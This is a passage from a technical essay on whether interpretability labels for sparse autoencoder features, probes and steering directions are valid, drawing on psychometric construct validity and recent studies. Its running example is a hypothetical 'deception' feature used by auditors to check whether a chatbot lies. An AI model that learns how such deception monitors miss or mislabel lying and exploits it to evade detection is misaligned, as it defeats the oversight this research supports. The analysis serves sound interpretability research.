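where r_xy is the observed correlation and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measures. If each has a reliability of 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.55 / √0.81 = 0.55 / 0.9 ≈ 0.61. Random error then explains little of the disagreement, and most of it must come from the two methods responding to different things. If each had a reliability of only 0.55, the corrected correlation would be 1, and the two methods could be very noisy measures of exactly the same thing.

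The corrected 0.61 is slightly above the 0.60 correlation between different traits measured by the same method, but this doesn't establish that the label is valid. Random error may have affected the 0.60 as well, so a fair comparison corrects both numbers or neither. The correction formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is doubtful for two probes that read the same activations.

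Retraining an SAE is a more informative test of its reliability than running it again on the same texts. The same SAE gives identical scores on every run, so rerunning it yields a reliability of 1, which can overestimate how reliable it is. If the SAE is retrained, the new dictionary may not contain the feature at all.

### Jingle and jangle

The jingle fallacy is the mistake of assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name. A probe trained on instructions to be dishonest and a feature that responds to spy stories may both be labeled "deception" but have little else in common. A low correlation between them, after correction for random error, suggests that the label is being used for two different things. The philosopher Jacqueline Sullivan uses the term "construct stability" for cases where researchers with different methods mean the same thing by a word.

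The jangle fallacy is the opposite mistake, assuming that two things are different because they have different names. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, and they generally correlated more closely with subtests of mental alertness. The test gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. There are many chances to make the same mistake with SAE dictionaries. The labels "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" in *The Secret Agenda* would be two names for one thing if both features responded to the same texts and had the same effects.

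A high correlation doesn't prove that two labels name the same thing, though. If every lie in a collection of texts appears in a legal document and every legal document contains a lie, a feature for lies and a feature for legal language will be active on the same texts. To tell the two features apart, a researcher has to find or write an honest contract and a lie in a casual conversation.

Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons why two methods fail to agree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. If "deception" in a language model is a collection of unrelated habits, improving the probe won't make it agree with the SAE.

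### Three views of what makes a label valid

Psychologists agree that a valid test measures what it is supposed to measure, but they disagree about what that means. Samuel Messick developed the most inclusive account. His *Validity* (1987) argues that construct validity is the only type of validity and that every other kind of evidence contributes to it. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of a score and the actions based on it, so a test is never valid in itself. Messick applies this definition to any record of consistent behaviour, including that of objects, so the activity of an SAE feature would qualify.

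On Messick's view, each use of a feature label needs its own argument. The label "deception" might be good enough for choosing which of a million conversations a person should read, but not for declaring a model honest. An investigator would have to look for two faults. One is what Messick calls construct underrepresentation, where the measure leaves out part of the construct. Feature 4217 would have this fault if it responded to lies about money but not to lies about feelings. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores also depend on something outside the construct, such as the formality of the text. If auditors approve a dangerous model because the feature misses the model's lies, the harm comes from a fault in the measure, and Messick would treat that harm as further evidence against the interpretation.

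*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) requires that the attribute being measured exist, a condition that Messick's definition does not state. It defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. *Validity and Truth*, an earlier analysis by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, compares the difference between validity and validation to that between truth and verification. Correlations and expert judgments can help show whether a test is valid, but they don't make it valid.

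On this realist view, a researcher has to decide whether the label on feature 4217 refers to deception in the text the model is reading or deception by the model itself, which the label leaves unclear. Deception in text certainly exists, so the researcher would need to test whether it causes the feature's activity. They could rewrite a story so that a character's false statement becomes an honest mistake, change as little else as possible, and see whether the activity falls. For deception by the model, the researcher first has to show that the model has a state of that kind. Steering does not establish that the attribute exists or that it causes the activity, since it shows how the feature affects the output rather than what makes the feature active.

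Operationism is the view that a concept is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman concluded in 1927 that, strictly speaking, two procedures define two concepts, which should have different names. Borsboom and colleagues apply this view to psychological tests. If intelligence is defined as the average score a person would get on a particular test, then that test measures intelligence perfectly, and every other test perfectly measures a different construct of its own.

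An operationist like Bridgman would ask very little of a feature label. "Deception" would simply mean "whatever makes feature 4217 of this dictionary active", and a probe for deception would measure something else, which should have a different name. No experiment could refute the label because it would be true by definition, but an auditor could learn nothing about lying from it. Campbell and Fiske also focus on procedures, but they require at least two different ones per construct. They identify the construct with what those procedures share with each other but not with measures of other traits.

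Borsboom and colleagues conclude that neither logic nor evidence forces anyone to accept a particular theory of measurement, so the meaning of validity remains partly open. But the way researchers use a label limits which theories they can adopt. A researcher who cites the activity of a "deception" feature as evidence that a model lied needs the label to refer to something beyond the procedure that produced it, and has to supply evidence that it does. A researcher can consistently treat "deception" as only a nickname for the feature, but then can't cite its activity as evidence of lying.

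### How the Mechanistic Validity project grades SAE features

The Mechanistic Validity project applies standards of this kind to interpretability research. It is a website, not a peer-reviewed publication, and the grades are its makers' own. Its page on SAE features, *Case Study*, grades the typical feature in a dictionary, not famous ones such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It uses five sets of criteria, based on philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability itself, and the overall grade is "weak" on all five. These are the grades for construct validity:

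| Criterion | Question about the label | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | Did anyone state in advance what would refute it? | unclear |
| Structural plausibility | Does the feature promote tokens that fit the label? | partial |
| Task specificity | Is the feature inactive on near misses, such as sarcasm and fiction? | not tested |
| Minimality | Does the feature have one role or several? | open question |
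| Convergent validity | Does another method find the same feature? | weak |

SAEs also get "weak" for reliability because dictionaries from different training runs have little in common. *Case Study* places SAE features as a class in the project's lowest tiers, between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive", and only the strongest individual features approach "Causally suggestive". It adds that many features may be real, but cautions that they may be properties of the dictionary rather than the model, since the SAE creates the features it then measures. Its own multitrait-multimethod matrix gives a result only for the comparison between two SAEs with different random starts, and has a question mark for every comparison between an SAE and another method.

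These grades are better read as an informed impression than as a survey, because the page cites only two papers. "Not tested" is too strong for the whole field. Templeton and colleagues checked that their "code error" feature was inactive on the same misspelling in ordinary English, which is the kind of near-miss test the criterion requires. But few of the millions of features in a large dictionary can have been checked this carefully, so the grade is probably fair for the typical feature.

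A companion page, *Construct Validity* (16 May 2026), turns the criteria into numbers for circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. For convergent validity, it divides the number of components that two methods both find by the number that at least one finds, and requires a result of at least 0.5. If each method picks ten attention heads, they must share at least seven, because sharing seven gives 7/13, or 0.54, while sharing six gives only 6/14, or 0.43. The two methods must also rest on different assumptions, so two kinds of ablation would not count. The project's own estimates range from about 0.67 for one well-known circuit to about zero for a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects.

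The page gives two inconsistent versions of Campbell and Fiske's test, and they can produce different results. The formula compares agreement about the same circuit with agreement about different circuits measured by different methods. The sentence below the formula instead uses different circuits measured by the same method for the comparison. The invented deception label passes the formula's version (0.55 against 0.20) but fails the sentence's version (0.55 against 0.60).

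### Is the evidence for a label circular?

*Case Study* also argues that the main evidence for SAE labels is circular. For example, someone might support the label "deception" by pointing out that the feature is active on texts about lying, but those are the same texts the labeller read. The labeller chose the word to fit those texts, so the texts could hardly have contradicted it.

The charge of circularity is correct for the original texts. Listing them next to a label illustrates what the label means but doesn't test it. *Case Study* also calls it circular to treat a deceptive text on which the feature is inactive as refuting the label, because the activations defined the feature in the first place. This is a mistake if the text is new, because the feature's activity on twenty texts does not determine its activity on the twenty-first, so the label's prediction for that text can be wrong.

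The scoring step in automated labelling already uses new texts. Suppose that a feature's top twenty texts have nothing important in common, but nineteen happen to mention a relative and the labeller writes "family conflict". The label looks excellent on the original texts. But if a judge uses it to predict which of a hundred new texts activate the feature, and half of them do, the judge should get about fifty right, which is no better than guessing. Scoring on new texts therefore catches labels that would look valid if they were tested only on the texts used to write them.

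*Construct Validity* applies this reasoning to circuits. It asks researchers to name a metric, a threshold and a dataset before they collect evidence, and it rules out testing a circuit on the prompts that led to its discovery. For feature 4217, researchers might decide in advance to count the label as wrong if its detection score is below 0.8 on 500 new texts. The texts that don't activate the feature would have to include fiction, sarcasm and honest error. Using new texts would also meet Cronbach and Meehl's requirement for fresh data.

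A test on held-out texts can lose its value in two ways. First, if the held-out texts come from the same collection as the original texts, they may share its coincidental patterns. For example, if nearly all the liars in a collection appear in court reports, the labels "deception" and "courtroom language" will both score well on new texts from that collection, and only texts from elsewhere can distinguish them. Second, a researcher may see a poor score, rewrite the label and test it again on the same texts. The new test is circular because those texts helped produce the label.

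Even a good score on suitable texts is closer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's scale, because the researcher has repeated the same kind of observation on a new sample. The score supports the claim that feature 4217 is active on texts about deception, but showing that the model uses the feature when it deceives requires evidence from another method.

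## Does what activates a component match what it does?

Suppose one researcher reads the texts that activate feature 4217, another steers the chatbot with it, and both conclude that it represents "deception". Agreement between these two methods is better evidence for the label than a high detection score, which depends only on what activates the feature. Since 2023, researchers have compared what activates neurons, SAE features and probe directions with what these components do. The two often do not match, but a mismatch does not always mean that the label is wrong.

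### Early tests on neurons and features

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested Bills and colleagues' labels for GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. The first test treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires on every text that refers to the concept it names and on no other text. The second treated the label as a claim that the neuron carries the concept to the model's output, so that changing the neuron's activation should change what the model predicts. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates in the first test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect in the second.

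The second result is weaker evidence against the labels than it looks. If a model spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, changing one of them may have no effect even though its label is accurate. Huang and colleagues themselves questioned whether single neurons were the right unit of analysis.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, looked for better ways to label components. One of their methods, Token Change, amplifies a component, records which tokens become more likely, and has a language model describe those tokens. In steering tests, descriptions written from activating texts often missed what a component did to the output, and descriptions written from the tokens it promotes did better. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall, both at capturing what activates a component and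 at capturing its effect on the output.

A description that combines what activates a component with what it promotes can hide a mismatch between the two. Suppose a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". The label "cute cats" covers all four words, but a reader cannot tell from it that the feature responds to cats of any kind, or that amplifying it produces affectionate words rather than more words about cats.

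### An agent that describes both ends

The cat example comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, who keep the two descriptions apart. They built an agent called DAFI on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each SAE feature, the agent writes a description of what activates it, a description of what it promotes when amplified, and a "functional" account of how the two are connected. For the cat feature, the functional account is that cats in the text push the model towards affectionate language. Each of the three has its own score:

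- For the input score, a language model uses the description to write sentences that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, 2ab / (a + b). If 90% of the first group and 50% of the second behave as expected, the score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4 ≈ 0.64, lower than the ordinary average of 0.7, so a description cannot do well by being too broad.
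- The output score is the share of the promoted tokens that fit the description, weighted by how much the feature promotes each one, minus a penalty for tokens that fit the description but that the feature suppresses.
- For the functional score, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the proposed connection.

DAFI's agent can revise its descriptions and gather new evidence for up to ten rounds. On 100 features from the small model Gemma-2-2B, it reached an input score of 91.4%, an output score of 66.7% and an average functional score of 4.0. Token Change had an output score of 27.8% on the same features, but DAFI used about 157 times as many language-model tokens per feature, so the gap mostly shows how much repeated revision can improve a description. In a run on 250 features, 8% of first drafts passed the thresholds for all three scores, compared with 80% of final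 versions.

The input score is the most informative of the three because it uses new texts. The output score is closer to a check on summarising, since the judge seems to compare the description with the same tokens the agent saw when writing it.

For 215 of the 250 features, both descriptions passed. Liu and colleagues sorted these features by how the two descriptions relate:

| Relation | Features | Active on | Promotes |
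|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent (same concept) | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift (different but connected concepts) | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break (no connection established) | 7.0% | "progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

For 70.7% of the features, what activates the feature and what it promotes are different concepts. This figure depends on the boundary between "equivalent" and "shift". For example, a feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" counts as a shift, although many people would say that both the citations and the promoted words are about legislation. When two researchers independently sorted 40 features, they chose the same relation for only 70% of them. The 7% for "break" may also be too low, because the agent keeps looking for a connection until the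 judge accepts one.

Most of these mismatches don't make the input-side label wrong. After a passage about tourism, resort names are a reasonable prediction, so a feature that contributes to this prediction should activate on one concept and promote another. But a label of one or two words normally describes only one of these concepts, and it will mislead people who use it for the other. For example, the public website Neuronpedia labels one feature "isolation and individualism". The feature is active on "alone" but promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", so steering with it would not make a model write about self-reliance.

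### What two annotators can confirm

To check the functional scores, two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 of the agent's accounts for plausibility. Neither saw the agent's scores or the other's ratings. They agreed with each other on whether an account was plausible enough to pass in 37 cases. One agreed with the agent's judge in 38 cases and the other in 37. The sample included features with low functional scores, so the researchers were not just approving every account.

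This shows that the score is a good substitute for an expert's impression, which is all Liu and colleagues claim, but not that the accounts are true. Two people with similar training judging the same descriptions are very similar methods in Campbell and Fiske's sense, so their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

People can also easily find a connection between two topics after the fact. The agent found none between "progress" and "whilst", but a person might suggest that the Victorians wrote a great deal about progress, in British English. That explanation is plausible but may not correspond to anything in the model. A stricter check would mix in false pairs, such as the tourism feature with the tokens promoted by a trucks feature, and count how often the annotators accepted them.

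Whether a functional account is true depends on what the model does when nobody interferes with it. Amplifying the tourism feature makes "Malibu" more likely, but the feature may contribute very little at its normal activation level in a travel article. A researcher could test this by ablating the feature while the model reads travel articles and checking whether resort names become less likely. If they don't, that would be evidence against the account.

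### The best probe and the best steering direction

The same question arises when researchers start from a concept. They often train a probe to detect the concept and then steer with the probe's direction, assuming that the direction that best detects the concept is also the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested this assumption on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The two main concepts were truthfulness, using true and false answers to trick questions, and sentiment, using positive and negative Yelp reviews.

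The simplest direction for a concept is the mean difference, Δμ, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It ignores how much the activations vary among texts of the same kind. A good probe gives less weight to activations that vary a lot for other reasons. Sadeghi and Becker used a formula that covers both cases and everything between them:

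w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Σ is a table of how the activations vary together within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is small, the direction takes the variation fully into account. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w is the mean difference. The researchers tried 13 values of λ plus the mean difference itself, and used each direction both as a probe and for steering.

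Steering directions are hard to compare fairly because a harder push changes both the target and everything else more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much each push changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and compared each direction at the strength that produced the same average change. This keeps the side effect equal on neutral text, though not necessarily on the questions and reviews themselves.

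In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe differed from the best steering direction, which was closer to the mean difference. The best probes scored a random positive example higher than a random negative one 96–98% of the time, while the mean difference did so 60–89% of the time. For steering towards truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe had 21–64% of the effect of the mean difference.

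For sentiment, the best probe at first steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better than the mean difference. But the probe used long extracts from reviews, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When the researchers used the same texts for both, the in-between direction lost its advantage in two of the three models, and a direction near the probe had only 22–54% of the mean difference's effect. For truthfulness in Gemma, however, matching the texts made a direction near the best probe steer 30% better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had become much weaker. How well a probe steers therefore depends on the set-up, but the separation between the best directions for probing and steering is stable. It appeared with matched texts in all six combinations of model and concept,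 and in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model.

They also transferred directions from one model to another by fitting a linear translation between the two models' activations, using only neutral text. A steering direction is a change in activations, so they translated it from the first model into the second. A probe scores activations, so they translated the second model's activations into the first model's activation space and scored them with the first model's probe. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the second model's own above-chance performance. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases.

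This suggests that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is thin. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive under the criteria Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. The twelve cases come from only three models, so a peculiarity of one model would affect most of them. The translations also fitted the test texts less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect.

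### How one concept can have two directions

The best probe and the best steering direction can differ even if the model has a single, clear representation of truth, so these results don't establish that "truthfulness" names one thing for probes and another for steering. For example, an invented model could have two activations. The first is the sum of truth (1 for true, −1 for false) and formality (1 for formal, −1 for casual), and the second is formality alone.

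| Answer | Activations | Probe: first minus second | Mean difference: first only |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, formal | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| true, casual | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| false, formal | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| false, casual | (−2, −1) | −1 | −2 |

The average true answer is at (1, 0) and the average false answer is at (−1, 0), so the mean difference points along the first activation. This direction is a mediocre probe because it gives a casual true answer and a formal false answer the same score. Subtracting the second activation cancels out formality, so the direction (1, −1) is a perfect probe.

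Now suppose the model's later layers use the first activation for truth and the second for formality. Adding a vector of length 1 along the mean difference raises truth by 1 and doesn't change formality. Adding a vector of the same length along the probe direction, (0.71, −0.71), raises truth by only 0.71 and makes the answer less formal. The second activation helps the probe remove noise, but it doesn't help with steering.

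A researcher can still calculate one direction from the other. Sadeghi and Becker do this with a result from brain imaging. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the pattern that the concept produces in them. In the table above, the first activation has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. For the probe (1, −1), the pattern is (2 × 1 − 1 × 1, 1 × 1 − 1 × 1) = (1, 0), which equals the mean difference. A researcher who compared the two raw directions would find them 45 degrees apart and might conclude that they represent different concepts, when both come from the same one.

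A gap between a probe and a steering direction does not by itself show that a label is wrong. This explanation should not be used to excuse every failure, but it can be tested. If it is correct, the effect of a push should depend on how much of the push lies along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker used this rule to predict where along their range steering would work best, and it gave the right region in all six combinations. It predicted the size of the effects less accurately, especially in Gemma. The result also depends on what the later layers do. If they subtracted the second activation from the first, as the probe does, the probe's direction would work better for steering.

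### A perfect match that never activates

An SAE also has separate directions for reading, in its encoder, and writing, in its decoder. To check whether an SAE has found a concept, researchers usually compare the concept's direction with the decoder directions. The standard measure is the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether a good match of this kind means that the feature responds to the concept. He used a toy model that compressed 32 artificial concepts into 8 activations and represented 22 of them well. For each of the 22, he found the closest item in an SAE's dictionary by absolute cosine similarity and counted values of at least 0.90 as a match. He then presented the concept alone 500 times and removed the matched feature's contribution to see what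 changed.

In a well-trained SAE, all 22 concepts had a match, but two of the matched features never activated for their concept, so ablating them had no effect. Their absolute cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998. In a worse SAE, three of 18 matched features never activated. The abstract's much higher figure of 77% refers to 17 of 22 closest items in an earlier run of the worse SAE, and Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having passed the 0.90 threshold.

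This happened because the toy model stored some concepts in pairs at opposite ends of one line, which saves space if the two rarely occur together. The SAE learned one feature for each line. Feature activations cannot be negative, so each feature was active only for the concept at the positive end. The matching procedure ignored the sign, so it matched the same feature to both concepts.

Ablating the silent features had no causal effect, but all five in the two SAEs could steer their concept when forced to a negative value. When Bal did this to one of them, the concept at the negative end rose 310 times as much as the other concepts moved on average. Steering with such a feature can therefore control its concept very precisely, even though monitoring the feature would never detect the concept.

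These rates come from a toy model and one training run for each SAE, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in chatbots. Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using example sentences for 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a match, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of the seven features never activated. More worryingly, one dictionary item was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. A researcher who searched for only one of these concepts would have had no reason to suspect that the item was also the closest match for the others.

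### Predicting an intervention from activations

Unusually, the correct directions for the toy concepts were known. In real models, researchers normally find features by looking for ones whose activity rises and falls with some behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that researchers can't, in general, use this evidence to predict what editing a feature will do.

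In their simplest example, two activations are always equal, but the model's output depends only on the second. A probe on the first activation predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising that activation by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising it has no effect. Running the model on ordinary text would not reveal this, because the two activations differ only when someone edits one of them.

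The general proof uses the same idea. Ordinary texts show how a model responds only to the combinations of activations they produce. Two models could give the same outputs for all of these combinations but respond in opposite ways to an edit that moves activations outside this range. No correlation or probe can tell the two models apart, however many texts it uses, because its inputs would be identical for both. In the small groups of prompts that Guo and colleagues examined, typical steering edits lay almost entirely outside the variation that the prompts produced.

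Anyone with access to the model can get the missing information from its gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each activation. Multiplying a small edit by this slope predicts the edit's effect. Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with that of a simple probe on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. The gradient typically predicted an effect only 3–5% as large as the probe implied, and small steering experiments closely matched the gradient's prediction. For ablations that changed the answer's probability, the gradient predicted the direction of change correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe.

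The probe's record looks worse than guessing, partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as a wrong answer. It read only the last token of the prompt. On three of the four models, roughly a third of the selected features affected the answer while the probe predicted almost no change, nearly always because the feature was inactive at the last token but active earlier. The gradient is accurate only for fairly small edits. Its predictions were badly wrong for most features when steering at five times a feature's highest observed activation.

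In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a discovery method ranked first for this kind of task barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it is an illustration and not a typical case. But a researcher who labeled both features "language of a country" based on when they activate would have given the same label to a feature that has little effect here and one that makes the correct answer less likely.

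### When an intervention creates its own path

Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that interventions can mislead researchers, just as activations can. A patch can change the model's answer through a route that the model does not use without the patch, as Lamsiyah and colleagues explain in their survey.

Suppose that a component has two activations. The first is 1 when the prompt is about Italy and −1 when it is about France, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second has a strong effect on the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts. The model actually gets the country from some other component. A researcher now patches the direction (0.71, 0.71) from the Italy run into the France run:

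1. The amount of the direction is 0.71 in the Italy run, where the activations are (1, 0), and −0.71 in the France run, where they are (−1, 0).
2. To make the amounts equal, the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1), to the France run.
3. The activations in the France run become (0, 1). The second activation is no longer 0, and the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome".

The researcher would probably label this direction "country" and report that it passes both kinds of test, since its value differs between the two countries and patching it changes the answer. But the model never uses the direction to pass on the country. The patch itself connected an activation that encodes the country but doesn't affect the answer to a second one that affects the answer but doesn't encode the country.

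Patching the two activations separately would expose the problem, because neither patch alone has any effect. No later layer uses the first activation, and the second is 0 in both runs. Another warning sign is that the activations (0, 1) never occur naturally. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend replacing a feature's activation with values it takes on real texts and comparing the result with that of an equally large edit elsewhere. For the strongest claims about a component's role, they also ask for tests of alternative pathways.

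If ablating a component changes nothing, the model may still normally use it, because the model may have another route to the same answer. These backup routes also complicate tests on attention heads.

Both problems would affect a test of feature 4217. The label might be right even if ablating the feature did not stop the chatbot from lying, because another component could have taken over. Amplifying the feature to ten times its normal level might make the chatbot lie even if the label is wrong, because such a large change could trigger a mechanism that ordinary lies don't use. A better test would start with a lie that the chatbot tells without steering, and set the feature to the level it has when the chatbot answers the same question honestly. If this stops the lie, and an equally large change to an unrelated feature does not, then the feature probably helps cause that lie.

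## Does a label single out one feature, and does it hold when the wording changes?

Suppose that feature 4217 activates on deception and a chatbot stops lying when a researcher turns the feature down. The label "deception" could still fit forty other features in the same dictionary, and an auditor who checked only feature 4217 would miss them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this problem descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, since several components share one description, which may be accurate for all of them.

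McCann counted how often features shared a label in a dataset that Marks, Rager and colleagues published with *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Experts wrote these labels by hand for SAE features in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The 722 features had 235 different labels, and 593 of them (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features.

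### How much a label narrows the choice

McCann measures the problem in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of possibilities, so it takes three bits to pick out one feature from eight. Suppose that the eight features have these invented labels:

| Label | Features with this label | Bits still needed after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| deception | 4 | 2 |
| secrecy | 2 | 1 |
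| legal clauses | 1 | 0 |
| poker | 1 | 0 |

Half of the features are labelled "deception" and a quarter "secrecy", so on average a reader still needs (4/8) × 2 + (2/8) × 1 = 1.25 bits. The labels have resolved the other 1.75 of the 3 bits. McCann calls this amount the descriptive resolution:

R = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ / N) × log₂ nₐ

where N is the number of features and nₐ is the number that have label a. It takes 9.50 bits to identify one of the 722 features. Their labels resolve 6.65 bits, or 70%, and leave 2.85, which is equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

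Labels can have high resolution and still be bad. Eight arbitrary names would resolve all 3 bits for the eight features, as long as each name was different. Features have serial numbers, so a label doesn't have to identify one by itself. Collisions matter when people use a label as though it identified a single feature, for example by writing that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" when there are 101 candidates.

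### Why detection scores miss collisions

A detection score tests a label against the activity of only one feature. McCann gives a trivial proof that two features with the same label get the same detection score if they are active on exactly the same test texts. In that case, no description of what activates the features could tell them apart.

Partial overlap is more worrying. Suppose that feature 4217 responds only to lies about money, feature 9034 responds only to lies about love affairs, and both are labelled "deception". If the inactive texts are sampled at random, few will contain lies of any kind, so the label will score well for both features even though it is too broad for either.

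McCann proposes discrimination scoring to catch this:

1. Find the features that are active on the texts most similar to those that activate feature 4217. The measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of texts that activate both features by the number that activate at least one.
2. For each of these neighbours, collect pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates only feature 4217, and the other activates only the neighbour.
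3. Give a judge the label of feature 4217 and ask how likely the feature is to be active on each text.
4. Count how often the text that really activates feature 4217 gets the higher rating.

One pair might be an embezzler's letter to the auditors and a husband's story about a hotel receipt. Both fit the label "deception", so a judge using it would have no reason to prefer either, and the label would score about 0.5 over many such pairs, the same as guessing. "Lies about money" would score close to 1. McCann estimates that testing against eight neighbours with four pairs each would cost about 32 times as much as a detection score, and reports no results from the method.

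McCann also proposes an alternative that takes less work, which is to divide each detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.9 for "plural nouns", which 101 features share, would fall to about 0.009. This correction is too crude, because renaming half of those features "nouns in the plural" would roughly double the adjusted scores without making the labels more informative.

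Lamsiyah and colleagues also support the principle behind discrimination scoring. They count a feature description as strongly supported only if it distinguishes the feature from similar ones and passes tests on difficult counterexamples. By that standard, an ordinary detection score is moderate evidence at best.

### Where the 722 features came from

To study how a model makes a verb agree with its subject, Marks and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", which differ only in grammatical number. They estimated how much each feature's activation affects the choice between "is" and "are", and kept the features with large effects. Because they selected features this way rather than at random, nearly any feature they kept will have something to do with singular and plural. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that they found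 circuits for subject-verb agreement in both models. They also examined the features behind a classifier that had learned to tell male professors from female nurses.

Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels in McCann's data are about grammatical number, and the other two are "she" and "he". Without the 307 features those thirteen labels cover, 286 of the remaining 415 (69%) still share a label, so the selection explains some of the label sharing but probably not most of it. The figure for a typical dictionary may be lower still, since some of the rarer labels probably also concern number.

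Two other things make the count too low. McCann treats two labels as the same only if they match word for word, so "promotes plural verbs" (18 features), "predicts plural verbs" (14) and "promotes plural verb forms" (9) count as three labels. The 722 features are also a small part of the dictionaries they came from, so a label that is unique in the sample may fit many features outside it.

McCann reports 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate, which should leave 746, but the paper's total is 722. The paper does not explain the missing 24, but they can't change the result much. Even if each had a unique label, 79.5% of the features would still share a label with another feature. The abstract also says that the "plural nouns" features span 18 layers, but a table in the paper shows 18 combinations of layer and component type.

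Some of the ambiguity also arises because McCann compared only the main labels and left out the annotators' notes. The annotators added notes to 70 features. For example, they noted that various "plural nouns" features were active in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages.

McCann expects language models to give different features the same label at least as often as these experts did, but did not test this. Language models do repeat labels, as in the transcoder study of deception, which listed several features called "reveal". But they can also write longer labels than the experts, whose labels averaged three words. Long labels will seldom match word for word, so measuring how often they repeat would require someone to judge when two labels mean the same thing.

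### One construct in several places

McCann found 106 labels on more than one feature, and 60 of them appeared in at least two layers. McCann argues that each of these 60 labels must refer to distinct mechanisms, because each SAE feature belongs to a single layer. The features are certainly distinct components, but a label is supposed to name a construct, and a construct can be present in more than one place.

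In the agreement circuits, a model given "The athlete that the managers like" has to ignore "managers" and choose a verb that fits "athlete". Marks and colleagues found that early features in Pythia-70M detect the number of the main subject, while other features detect the clause that interrupts the sentence. They also found that the model carries the number information to the end of that clause, where later features promote the matching verb form. A model that works this way needs number information at several stages, so finding the same label at more than one of them is not a fault. McCann accepts that some collisions may be "benign" for this reason.

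Some features share a label with others at the same site, so differences between sites can't explain every repeated label. The 101 "plural nouns" features occupy 18 sites, an average of more than five per site, or nearly three if McCann counted the same site in both models only once. All ten features labelled "she" are at a single site. When several features at one site have the same label, either the dictionary contains duplicates or the features differ in some way that the label leaves out, as when a large dictionary splits one concept into narrower ones.

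In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) treat duplicate features as a fault in the dictionary, which should ideally have one feature for each concept. In hundreds of SAEs, they found that the features responsible for the largest share of total activation were harder to interpret than others and more often redundant, meaning that another feature had almost the same decoder direction. If redundant features tend to get the same label, collisions may be most common among the features an auditor is most likely to see.

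Researchers could tell these cases apart. If two features in different layers represent the same construct, they should be active on the same words, and ablating the earlier one should weaken the later one. Duplicates should have nearly the same direction and respond to the same texts. If each feature responds to texts that the other does not respond to, the label is too broad. McCann ran none of these tests on the "plural nouns" features, so we don't know how many of the 101 share a construct.

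### The same content in Serbian

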